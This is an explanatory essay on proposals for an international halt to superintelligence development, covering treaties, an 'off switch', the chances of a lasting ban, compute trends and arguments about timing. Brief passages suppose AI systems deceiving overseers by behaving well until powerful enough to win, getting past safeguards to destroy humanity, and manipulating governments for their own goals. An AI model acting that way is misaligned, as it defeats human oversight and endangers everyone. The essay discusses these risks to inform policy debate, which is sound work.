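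Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign such a treaty, so they sketch a gradual approach. The United States and China would begin by making joint declarations and sharing some information. Later they would disclose where their data centres are, test inspection methods and give notice of large training runs, and finally adopt the full limits. Past arms control often proceeded this way, but the START treaty of 1991, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Scher and colleagues warn that delay spreads chips more widely and makes AI harder to control.

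### An off switch before a halt

Six months before the draft treaty, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, proposed a plan that requires less agreement at the start. Countries would first build an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI work everywhere on demand. Barnett and Scher expect and want a worldwide halt to follow. To build an off switch, governments need only agree that they should be able to stop if they later decide to, whereas an immediate ban requires them to agree that AI is already too dangerous to continue. Even a government that doubts AI could escape human control might want an off switch to protect against terrorism.

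Barnett and Scher compare their plan with three others: an American national project to dominate AI, light regulation of private companies, and a stand-off in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. Theirs is the only plan they rate as low-risk for loss of control. They also rate its risks of misuse and war as low, and the risk that it locks in a bad regime or bad values as medium. These ratings are their own judgements, and they apply to a halt that countries have already put in place. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of getting countries to that point as a drawback of the plan.

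Somebody also has to use the off switch in time. Yudkowsky and Soares support kill switches in AI chips as a cheap precaution but do not think they solve the problem. There may be no warning shot (an accident serious enough to persuade people that they must restrain AI), and governments may respond badly if there is one. Still, much of an off switch would consist of chip registers and inspections that the treaty also needs, so people who disagree about when to halt could build it together.

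### What PauseAI asks for

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations. The October 2024 version of its proposal (PauseAI, 2024) would create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers could train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if they could guarantee safety. A system would count as more powerful if it had over a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities.

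PauseAI's computation limit is ten times MIRI's. Its limit on abilities is much stricter in practice, because companies now sell many models that outperform GPT-4, some trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. PauseAI also suggests restricting the publication of more efficient algorithms and slowing the improvement of hardware, so the objection about policing ideas applies to its plan too.

In February 2026 PauseAI called a demonstration outside the European Parliament to ask the European Union to open talks on a global treaty. That month, more than 300 marchers in London also demanded that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. Fournes, who leads PauseAI, wants Donald Trump to negotiate a pause with Xi Jinping, and wants Britain to host a treaty summit. The group thinks individual countries, above all the United States, should pause at once, but it does not expect any country to maintain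 a pause for long if its rivals do not pause too.

Another protest movement, Stop the AI Race, asks for a temporary international halt to larger models, including in China. According to the Hindustan Times article *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, existing systems would stay in use, and researchers would move to narrower AI or to safety research.

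### When the halt would end

All these proposals leave some route to more powerful AI, but they set very different conditions. PauseAI requires both a guarantee of safety and strong democratic control. It also accepts that alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals people intend, may have no solution. In that case, its pause on training such systems would become permanent.

Aguirre is closer to supporting a permanent halt. He thinks AI that surpasses people in every way would be inherently uncontrollable, and that even solving alignment would leave the dangers of war and concentrated power. He still allows that humanity may one day choose to build such systems, once it has the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely. Until then, he would use Tool AI to improve medicine, education and government, so people would gain a good deal even if the halt never ended.

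Yudkowsky and Soares think the halt should last until people find a way to build superintelligence without dying from it. They suggest that biochemists work on making people smarter. This could help, since smarter researchers might solve a problem that current researchers have not.

Barnett and Scher want "justified confidence" that work can resume without catastrophic risk, and they think gaining it might take decades of research. The draft treaty has a similar aim, and the conditions for lifting its halt might include years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods will work on superintelligence, and a single development project under global supervision. Governments could add other conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment.

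Scher and colleagues grant that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they prepare for one lasting decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is and the other problems also need time. Some AI companies hope to shorten the work by having AI do the safety research. Scher and colleagues consider this an irresponsible gamble, since the first systems able to help might not be good enough to solve the problem, or might be misaligned.

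The draft has no expiry date, and those conditions are only suggestions. The Executive Council could permanently raise the training limits only by unanimous agreement. If China decided that superintelligence was now safe to build and the United States disagreed, the halt would continue unless China withdrew. If it did withdraw, China would have to give up its large groups of chips.

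## The case that no halt would begin in time or last

Someone can accept that superintelligence would be catastrophic and still doubt that governments would begin a halt in time or keep to it. Perhaps nobody will be frightened enough before it is too late. Even if a ban did begin, rivalry between countries or the falling cost of building AI might make it fail.

### What a lasting ban requires

Cappelen and colleagues look for an equilibrium that could last thousands of years, so a treaty that lasted only while its founders held power would fail their test. Governments might enforce a ban through an agreement like those on chemical weapons, or a taboo might form around research into more capable AI, as one has around human cloning. The taboo would probably matter more over thousands of years, because few governments have lasted even a few centuries.

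They describe three challenges to such a ban. One is that people do not agree that AI threatens human survival, and without agreement it is hard to see why they would ban it. Cappelen and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who observed in 2024 that governments can bend whole industries to their will in wartime because everyone sees the emergency. AI had only "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in". (He was speaking two years before the incidents of July 2026.)

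Another challenge is temptation, since AI has many profitable uses and engineers enjoy making more powerful systems. The last challenge is collective action, which would remain a problem even if every government and company agreed about the danger. Whoever builds advanced AI could gain enormously, while everybody shares the risk. A company that stops on its own gives up the gain and barely reduces the danger, since its rivals carry on.

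A ban becomes harder the longer it is delayed, because people find it more difficult to resist further development as AI spreads through private life, culture and the economy. Cappelen and colleagues warn of "points of no return". That phrase is a little strong, because a society that depends on today's AI could keep it and still refuse anything more powerful. But dependence would make wider bans, such as one on all machine learning, extremely painful.

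A ban that works may also weaken its own support. If it prevents every AI disaster, later generations may wonder why they are giving up AI's benefits. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point about safe AI. They think it is not an equilibrium, because developers will push for more power as long as systems behave well.

### Routes to a ban

For a ban to happen anyway, decision-makers must come to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, conclude that the danger outweighs the benefits, and coordinate. The major governments might decide, after long public debate, that extremely powerful AI is too dangerous to build. Cappelen and colleagues offer the end of chattel slavery as a precedent, though abolition took many decades and some countries kept slavery legal well into the twentieth century. Rulers might also ban more powerful AI for selfish reasons, to protect their own authority, if they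 realise it could upset an order that favours them. They would not need to believe that AI could cause extinction, but rulers who fear losing power might equally want the most powerful AI for themselves.

Future AI systems might also persuade humanity to adopt a ban on AI research that it lacked the wisdom to adopt alone. Their motive could be the one described by the legal scholar Peter Salib, who has argued that AI will not want to improve itself because a more capable successor might not share its goals. Such a ban would come dangerously late, since a system able to persuade every major government to adopt it could presumably persuade them of other things too.

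Cappelen and colleagues consider accidents one of the most plausible routes to a ban. A shared shock could convince people of the danger and help them coordinate, for example by making the capability that caused the accident an obvious thing to ban. But small accidents, which are likely, will probably not lead to a ban, and an accident large enough to cause one is much less likely. AI must also clearly be the cause, and there must be no easy fix, or people will blame human error and adjust the system. A near-accident might be enough. So might a fake one staged by people who want a ban, but if anyone exposed it, the public would be slower to believe a real warning.

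Accidents have held back airships and nuclear power, but Cappelen and colleagues concede that no lesson from an accident has shaped a technology for as long as a thousand years. Many harms lead to no ban. Air pollution kills roughly seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, yet people have not banned polluting devices, and cars keep getting bigger.

Because they hope an accident would lead to a ban, they conclude that safety work can make a ban less likely by preventing accidents. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city, and a safety technology that stops it. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same safeguard and destroys humanity. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to turn any accident that does happen into a ban. They also see some reason to make companies pay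 for harm afterwards, instead of requiring a licence before release, partly because liability is less likely to prevent accidents.

### The replies on accidents

*Philosophy of AI*, which published the paper, also published four replies. In one, *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. Their biggest practical worry is that there may be no smaller accident that could be used as a warning to bring about a ban. A dangerous system might behave well until it is powerful enough to win.

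Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, raises a related moral problem. A regulator who keeps safety rules loose in the hope of an accident uses the victims as a mere means to help others. The regulator arguably avoids this by keeping the rules loose only to promote growth, but then nobody is aiming for an accident of the right size, and human survival depends largely on luck.

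Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in any morally relevant sense. They would only put extra effort into using an accident to bring about new policy. This is a fair answer to the charge of causing accidents, but it fits less well with their sympathy for liability rules, which appealed to them partly because such rules prevent fewer accidents.

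Vredenburgh also doubts that accidents would give warning of every kind of danger. Some risks are "accumulative" and build up as institutions come to depend on interconnected AI systems, much as banks gradually ran down their reserves before the financial crisis. The system absorbs each shock until it reaches a tipping point, so no earlier accident is bad enough to cause alarm. She suggests regular stress tests, like those central banks now run.

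She is equally doubtful about reflection. The precautionary principle, influential in European regulation, roughly forbids policies that are sufficiently likely to cause very serious harm. Whether it forbids AI depends on how many decisions someone considers together. If, for example, each of a hundred new systems carried a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, no single one would look alarming, but the combined chance would be almost 10%. The principle doesn't specify whether to judge the systems individually or together, and politicians tend to think in the short term.

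Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a point about politics. They argue that an ideal decision-maker would still ban AI at some stage, because each year of development makes another more likely, and that should count as part of the risk. Eventually the risk must pass any fixed limit, even if nobody can tell in which year. That is a good reason to stop early, but it doesn't give negotiators the date or measurable threshold they need.

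### A ban through labour unrest

Sterri and Skjelbred think job losses are more likely than accidents to produce a ban. If AI replaces workers quickly, many will be unemployed while they look for work or retrain, and some may not retrain because they expect AI to take the next job too. Companies could hardly dismiss mass unemployment as a fixable glitch, as they can with an accident. Unions, small businesses and other groups that take little interest in AI safety would then have a reason to demand a ban on frontier research. Labour movements might also coordinate across borders better than a small safety community could.

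This plan depends on rapid automation. If automation is gradual, workers move into new sectors, governments calm them with concessions, and people who lose their jobs blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might support faster automation for a while and oppose measures that would soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

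They acknowledge that unemployed experts might help terrorists, that economic chaos could bring authoritarian governments to power, and that international tension could make nuclear war more likely. The strategy could also undermine itself, because workers would hardly trust a movement that had helped to automate their jobs. One part of the safety community would have to speed up automation while another organised the backlash, and the plan might fail if the public found out.

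Dangerous AI might also arrive before the unrest. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that widespread automation should come first, because AI companies need enormous investment and so must keep releasing products that make money. But investors pay for expected profits as well as current ones, and a company could use its best system for its own research long before most employers had adopted it.

Cappelen and colleagues add that they know of no good example of labour unrest permanently banning automation in a field. It usually causes only a delay, as with the Luddites. A small exception is New Jersey, where drivers still may not pump their own petrol because of a law that grew out of worries about automation. Unrest in one country also does little to change policy in another, which is a particular problem in China, where independent trade unions are not permitted. And rapid automation makes an economy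 more dependent on AI, so it could bring the anger and the points of no return at the same time. Cappelen and colleagues are unsure which would matter more.

Sterri and Skjelbred count a temporary moratorium as a ban, and would prefer reliable alignment and control to a permanent ban. Their route, which relies on anger about jobs, looks more promising for a pause than for a permanent ban, because the anger would have to last only as long as the pause.

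### What probability to give a ban

Cappelen and colleagues work out what imaginary people with different views should conclude, without committing themselves to a probability that a ban will succeed. In their model, humanity survives if extremely powerful AI proves too hard to build, people ban it, its goals are harmless, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. AI destroys humanity only if all four safeguards fail, so the probability of that outcome is the product of the four probabilities of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have failed.

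| Imagined person | Chance that a ban succeeds | Chance that AI destroys humanity | The same chance if no ban could succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 6% | 13% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 30% | 48% | 68% |
| "Alignment fan" | 20% | 22% | 27% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 66% | 73% |

The last column is calculated from their figures. Even the "cultural plateau fan", who trusts a ban more than any other safeguard, thinks it is more than twice as likely to fail as to succeed. That person still has good reason to work for a ban, because without that safeguard the chance of destruction rises by 20 percentage points.

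Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's view and think the risk is at least 5%. In another reply, the philosopher Leonard Dung points out that their method gives only an upper limit on the risk, because it leaves out other ways humanity might survive, such as well-behaved AI systems restraining dangerous ones. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. The remaining reply, by Rory Svarc, defends the prospects for alignment. If he is right, a ban is less necessary.

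### Competition between societies

Tegmark's worry that countries which keep a technology will overpower those that give it up is a case of a more general theory. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, explained the theory in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He said that technology opens a door and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through", so in the long run the societies that survive are those that use powerful technology, whatever their members would have preferred.

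This can happen without frequent wars, because leaders anticipate the threat. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a plane to crash.

His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. He says they brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese lost the technology. This is an overstatement, since Japan never gave up guns entirely. In 1853 the American Commodore Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated their cannons and promised to come back with more ships. After 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, points out that Japan could hold out for so long only because the sea protected it.

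Perry came from outside the area that had stopped. A worldwide halt would have no outsiders, so the example is a much stronger argument against a halt by some countries than against a halt by all of them. A country in a worldwide halt could still gain an advantage over the others by cheating, if the technology benefited it. Nobody would gain an advantage by building superintelligence if it killed the people who built it. But a government might not believe that it would, and systems slightly less capable than the fatal one could be extremely useful.

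Critics complain that arguments like Dafoe's treat progress as a force with a will of its own. From around the 1980s, sociologists and historians called social constructivists studied in detail how particular technologies developed. They found that people chose among competing designs and reached many dead ends, and that nothing settled in advance what a bicycle would look like. Some critics now say that treating AGI as inevitable discourages citizens from imagining alternatives. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that many accounts of the future of AI understate how institutions and interests shape technology. *No True Scotland*, an essay on technological history, collects surprising differences between premodern societies as evidence that technology can take more paths than people assume. That evidence is weaker for the modern world, where ideas and armies travel much faster.

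Dafoe replies that both sides can be right, because people who study individual decisions see choice and people who study centuries see persistent trends. He compares the constructivists to scientists who know that wind and stones make waves, and who dismiss a colleague's claim that the moon moves the sea because nobody has explained how it could. In his own explanation of the trends, people make all the decisions, but under pressure from other people. Agreements can reduce that pressure, which leaves more room for a halt than talk of inevitability suggests. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era.

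Bostrom made the related claim in 2002 that it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. The physicist Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks this dismisses partial bans too quickly. He compares them to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He thinks opposition has probably stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive, so commercial potential depends partly on public opinion.

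Bostrom allowed that rules that are sometimes broken may be good enough for something like ozone-destroying chemicals, where a few breaches do little harm. Such rules would be much less useful if one superintelligence could kill everyone. But Bostrom also limited his claim to technologies that do not need rare materials or large factories. Advanced AI chips need such factories, and Nielsen thinks copying ASML's machines might take well over a decade. AI will remain an exception to Bostrom's claim only as long as it needs so many of those chips.

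### Falling computing requirements

Scher and colleagues' figure of a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for training is close to an estimate from Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. In 2024, its researchers estimated that the computation needed to train language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a plausible range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

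Suppose that training a particular system takes 5×10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as the largest known training runs of 2025. If the requirement falls threefold a year, then after ten years it is:

5×10²⁶ ÷ 3¹⁰ ≈ 8.5×10²¹ FLOP

MIRI's draft treaty would allow a run of this size without approval. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a declared facility, could finish it in about six days. The compute required would fall below the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six years. If it fell only 1.2-fold a year, the same system would still need about 8×10²⁵ FLOP after ten years and would stay above the ceiling for 34 years.

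A superintelligence might need far more computation than this example, but if the computation needed keeps falling threefold a year, each extra factor of ten gives a halt only about two more years. Nobody knows where this trend will stop, but it cannot continue for ever. After twenty years, a single H100 could train the system in under three minutes, which is hard to believe.

Nobody knows how far a ban on research could slow progress, either. Going from threefold to 1.2-fold a year means cutting yearly progress by about five-sixths on a logarithmic scale. A ban could plausibly achieve much of that, because it would discourage the few leading researchers and come with limits on training that would restrict their experiments. In 2025, researchers at MIT found that much of the progress since 2012 appears only in large training runs. Improvements that also help small models could explain less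 than a hundredfold gain over eleven years, or about 1.5-fold a year at most. A halt that forbids large runs would make the improvements that depend on them much harder to find and test.

Dafoe says in the 80,000 Hours interview that researchers understood the basic method for training neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make it useful, and that once computing is cheap, any doctoral student can experiment. Limits on chips should therefore slow the discovery of new methods too. But each improvement lets more people afford the next experiment, and existing AI systems could also do some of the research themselves.

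If the computing power needed to train the system fell 1.2-fold a year, that would be slow enough for a pause of a few decades, but not for a permanent halt that relied on controlling chips. After a century, a single H100 chip could train the system in less than two hours. The halt would then depend on nobody wanting to build it, or on close surveillance of anyone who might.

### How long a halt could last

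As an illustration, if a halt had the same chance *p* of breaking down each year, its chance of lasting *n* years would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of breakdown | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

A halt would have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years only if its chance of breaking down each year were about one in ten thousand. That standard is very demanding because the figure has to cover every way the halt could fail, including wars, secret projects and governments withdrawing. If ten countries could each end the halt, and each had a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, the total yearly chance would already be about 1%.

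Cappelen and colleagues use the same reasoning, that small risks add up, against the hope that people can go on supervising dangerous AI for thousands of years. It counts just as much against a ban, but the consequences of failure are very different. If supervision of a hostile superintelligence fails, humanity may not get another chance. After a ban fails, somebody still has to build the dangerous system, so governments may have time to restore the ban.

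The yearly risk of the halt failing would probably change over time. It could rise as dangerous AI came to require less computing power. If it began at 0.1% and doubled every decade, the halt would more likely than not fail within 60 years. But the risk could also fall if a taboo against the research took hold. The companies that would lobby against the ban would disappear, fewer people would have the necessary skills, and new generations would grow up thinking of the research as shameful. If the risk began at 1% and halved every 50 years, the halt would have about a 48% chance of lasting indefinitely. With a constant 1% risk, it would almost certainly fail within a thousand years.

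Supporters of a halt can also reply that a temporary one would still be worth having. Even with a constant 1% chance of ending each year, a halt would last a century on average, longer than the decades Scher and colleagues have in mind. Most people alive when it began would live out their lives, and researchers would have more time to work on alignment.

The model that Cappelen and colleagues use makes this benefit easy to miss, because a ban that collapses after 50 years counts as a failure even though it might have improved the chances of the other safeguards. Their "cultural plateau fan" gives alignment only a 20% chance if there is no plateau. If a temporary ban raised that to 50%, the chance of destruction after the ban collapsed would be about 43%, compared with 68% without a ban. The improvement depends on people using the time well. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that a ban driven by anger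 about jobs might stigmatise alignment research too, which could leave humanity no better prepared when the ban ended.

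## The case that a lasting halt would itself be a disaster

Some people who fear superintelligence also fear a successful permanent halt. A civilisation that never built superintelligence might lose most of its potential or be destroyed by something else. It might also need a dangerously powerful government to enforce the halt.

### Permanent stagnation

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) counts "permanent stagnation" as a kind of existential catastrophe, though it need not kill anyone. Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which he defines as productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Progress might level off far below that point if, for example, a stable global regime blocked new technology.

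He treats stagnation as comparable to extinction because both would prevent so much future life. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10¹⁶ people could still live here, for a total of about 10¹⁸ years of life. If people spread through the reachable universe, the total is at least 10³⁴ years. A civilisation that halted and stayed on Earth for the whole billion years would therefore have about one part in 10¹⁶ of the possible years of life, so by this count halting would lose almost as much as extinction.

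The calculation assumes that value adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts equally whether or not the person exists yet. Bostrom states these assumptions openly, but many people reject them. Someone who thinks morality mainly concerns people who will exist whatever we choose has little reason to regret that other galaxies stay uninhabited.

The argument against halting AI also depends on the premise that humanity cannot realise its potential without AI. Some longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, argue that settling other star systems and guarding against every natural disaster would take more intelligence than people have unaided. They may be right that AI would make this much faster, but a civilisation with a billion years ahead of it does not need to hurry. A narrow halt would let people go on improving rockets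 and medicine, perhaps with the help of Aguirre's Tool AI. If they reached the stars that way, they would avoid most of the loss Bostrom describes without ever building a superintelligence. The charge of permanent stagnation is much stronger against a halt to all technology.

Bostrom also suggests a rule of thumb for altruists, "maxipok", which is to maximise the chance of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Taken literally, a permanent halt always fails this test, because permanent stagnation counts as an existential catastrophe. Under the rule, it would be better to launch a superintelligence with a 99% chance of killing everyone, since that leaves a 1% chance of an acceptable outcome. Bostrom does not claim that the rule holds without exception, and the 99% case suggests that it is a poor guide to permanent halts, since by its standard a peaceful world of a billion people is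 no better than an empty one.

### Stalling at a dangerous level of technology

The philosopher William MacAskill raises a more immediate worry in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). People can already build nuclear weapons and may soon be able to engineer very deadly diseases, and if technology stopped here, they would still lack reliable defences against either. He compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff with no rope, who would eventually tire and fall if they stayed still and can reach safety only by climbing up.

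According to *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a critical review of the book in The New Republic, MacAskill finds "technological stagnation" terrifying but does not think nuclear war or climate change would necessarily end civilisation. Most of the danger of stagnation must then come from elsewhere, above all from engineered diseases. MacAskill was mainly thinking of a slowdown that nobody chooses, but a deliberate halt to all technology would leave people exposed to the same dangers.

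Over a long halt, the risk from other dangers adds up, as does the risk that the halt breaks down. If the risk of a catastrophe unrelated to AI is 0.1% a year, a halted civilisation has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and a less than 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

The figure of 0.1% a year, or about 10% per century, is a guess, though a common sort. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, uses it in an essay on "capability restraint", his term for slowing, limiting or stopping AI development for safety. If the natural risk of extinction is one in ten thousand per century, it is a thousand times smaller, so nearly all of this danger comes from people's weapons and laboratories.

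That gives defenders of a halt a good reply, because people can reduce dangers that they create. If the risk began at 0.1% a year and halved every century, the civilisation would have about an 87% chance of surviving indefinitely. Better vaccines, air filters and arms control could all help, and a ban on advanced AI alone would permit all of them. A ban on all technology would make the risk much harder to reduce. A world that had stopped at the technology of the 1920s would have had to burn coal and oil until they ran out.

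In *Why safety is not safe* (2009), the LessWrong contributor rwallace argues that when one civilisation stalled in the past, as China did after it gave up its ocean voyages, another carried on and could later revive it. In a globalised world there may be no outside civilisation left to do this. That makes a worldwide halt easier to keep, but it also means that nobody could rescue the world if the halt was a mistake. The essay claims that people react to vivid dangers and overlook slow decline, and concludes that they should develop technology as quickly as possible. That does not follow, since a vivid danger can also be real, and slow decline leaves time to change course.

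### The interests of people alive today

The case against a long halt can rest on the interests of people alive today, without appealing to the distant future. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people now alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

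He supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If a superintelligence works as intended, it brings medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes wrong, everyone dies at once. Faced with a choice between launching now and never launching, people would live longer on average by launching as long as the risk *x* satisfies:

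(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any risk below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety research gradually lowers the risk. The yearly risk of dying is *m*₀ before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). The launch risk starts at *p*₀ and declines at the continuous rate *r*. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is then:

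*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. The table gives some of his results. The yearly fall is a percentage of the remaining risk, so a fall of 10% takes a risk of 20% down to 18% in the first year.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | Never |
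| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Most of the delays are short, either because safety improves quickly and the work is soon done, or because it hardly improves and waiting does little to reduce the risk. Long delays are worthwhile only when the risk starts high and falls slowly.

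The pattern holds less reliably if people care more about the near future than about distant centuries. When Bostrom discounts future years of life by 3% a year, a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year justifies waiting 29 years instead of launching at once. If the risk stays at 50%, the discount justifies never launching. But if life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, launching at once is again the better choice in both cases.

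In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once a system is ready to launch, because researchers can test it and use it to help with their work. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and hold it back for some months or a few years. Bostrom then adds safety tests that a dangerous system tends to fail. With these tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

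Someone who is old, sick or poor has more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while a healthy young person has time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the delay further. But many people also want their grandchildren to grow up and humanity to continue, and a calculation that counts only their own remaining years leaves that out.

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations. In 2003 he argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile for their sake if it reduced existential risk. A delay of a few centuries would take a trivial part of a billion-year future, whereas extinction would take all of it. Carlsmith thinks ignoring future people in a decision like this would be "a morally glaring omission".

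In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does recommend moving quickly towards a system that is ready to launch, but he says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. He is also less than certain of his main claim, that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. He calls this "clear" in the working paper but only "plausible" in the forum version.

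### When another year's wait pays

The trade-off is easier to follow one year at a time. Let *p* be the risk that a superintelligence launched now destroys humanity, *b* the risk of dying from something else during a year's wait, and *d* the amount by which a year of safety work would reduce *p*. A launch now succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. If people wait, they must survive the year and then launch at the lower risk, so waiting improves their chances if:

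(1 − *b*)(1 − *p* + *d*) > 1 − *p*

Dividing both sides by 1 − *b* and rearranging gives:

*d* > *b*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *b*)

The rule assumes that a successful launch ends the background risk. If some of that risk would remain afterwards, waiting adds less risk, so an even smaller fall in *p* would justify waiting.

| Launch risk *p* | Yearly background risk *b* | Waiting pays if *p* falls by more than |
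|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 0.08 percentage points |
| 20% | 0.75% | 0.6 points |
| 20% | 2.5% | 2 points |
| 95% | 0.1% | 0.005 points |
| 95% | 0.75% | 0.04 points |

Carlsmith's background risk of 0.1% covers existential catastrophes unrelated to AI, so it suits someone who cares about humanity's survival. His figure of 0.75% is the share of people who die each year, about 60 million out of 8 billion, and suits someone who cares about individuals now alive. From these figures, he estimates that delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. The rule gives a similar range for a launch risk of 20%. He thinks safety research could easily achieve such a reduction for some years, though maybe not for decades.

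Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which explains much of his preference for a short delay. He gets this figure by turning an average of 40 remaining years of life into the same yearly risk for everybody, but most people who die in a given year are old. The actual rate is about 0.75%, less than a third of his. With that rate in his formula, the best delay for a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year rises from 8 months to about 11 years. Eight months is much too short, though 11 years is somewhat too long because people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged during the wait.

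Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept bigger gambles. An individual faces a higher background risk than humanity does, and so needs faster safety progress to justify waiting.

However, nobody knows *d*, because no one has measured how far safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, as the economist Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan works through a scenario, based on the judgements of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk. A delay of up to a year, with spare computing power devoted to safety research, reduces the risk to 8%, even if the research is only just productive enough for the plan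 to work. A reduction that large would pass the test in every row of the table, but it comes from assumed numbers. Existing AI systems can also cause harm during the delay, which adds to *b*.

### A halt with no end

The waiting rule cannot justify a permanent halt. If safety research stops making progress, so that *d* is zero, the rule implies launching immediately, even if the risk is 99%. This is because, under the rule, a year of waiting counts only as preparation for the launch, and not for the lives people lead in the meantime.

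A permanent halt needs a comparison between two whole futures. Let *V* be the value of a future with safe superintelligence and *H* the value of the halted future, allowing for the chance that some other disaster cuts it short. If a failed launch is worth nothing, the halt is better when:

*H* > (1 − *p*)*V*

If launching superintelligence carries a 20% risk of disaster, a permanent halt is justified only if the halted future is worth more than 80% as much as a future with safe superintelligence. If the risk is 95%, the halted future need only be worth more than 5% as much. Yudkowsky and Soares, who regard disaster as almost certain, can therefore defend a permanent halt much more easily than someone who puts the risk at 20%.

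People who agree about the risk can still disagree about a halt, because they assign different values to *H* and *V*. Bostrom's limit of 97% follows from the same comparison, with *H* equal to 40 years of life and *V* equal to 1,400. For someone who counts all the lives that people could lead among the stars, *H* may be tiny compared with *V*, so almost any chance of success justifies a launch. But if a free and prosperous world without superintelligence would be 90% as good as one with it, a permanent halt is better whenever the risk exceeds 10%.

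A permanent halt must also be better than a long pause. Suppose that 50 years of research would reduce the launch risk from 20% to 5%, with a background risk of 0.1% a year. The chance of surviving those years and then launching successfully is about 90%, so the halted future would have to be worth more than 90% of *V*, up from 80% before. A permanent halt therefore makes most sense if the launch risk stays high however long people work on reducing it.

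Bostrom describes how a "brief moratorium" could become a permanent one, a "permaban", even if the risk fell. People often put off something frightening when it is close. The people deciding might also always be those who are neither very old nor very sick, and who would personally prefer to wait a few more decades. By the time those decades have passed, a new group with the same preference has replaced them. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, but a single international body with wide discretion would face none.

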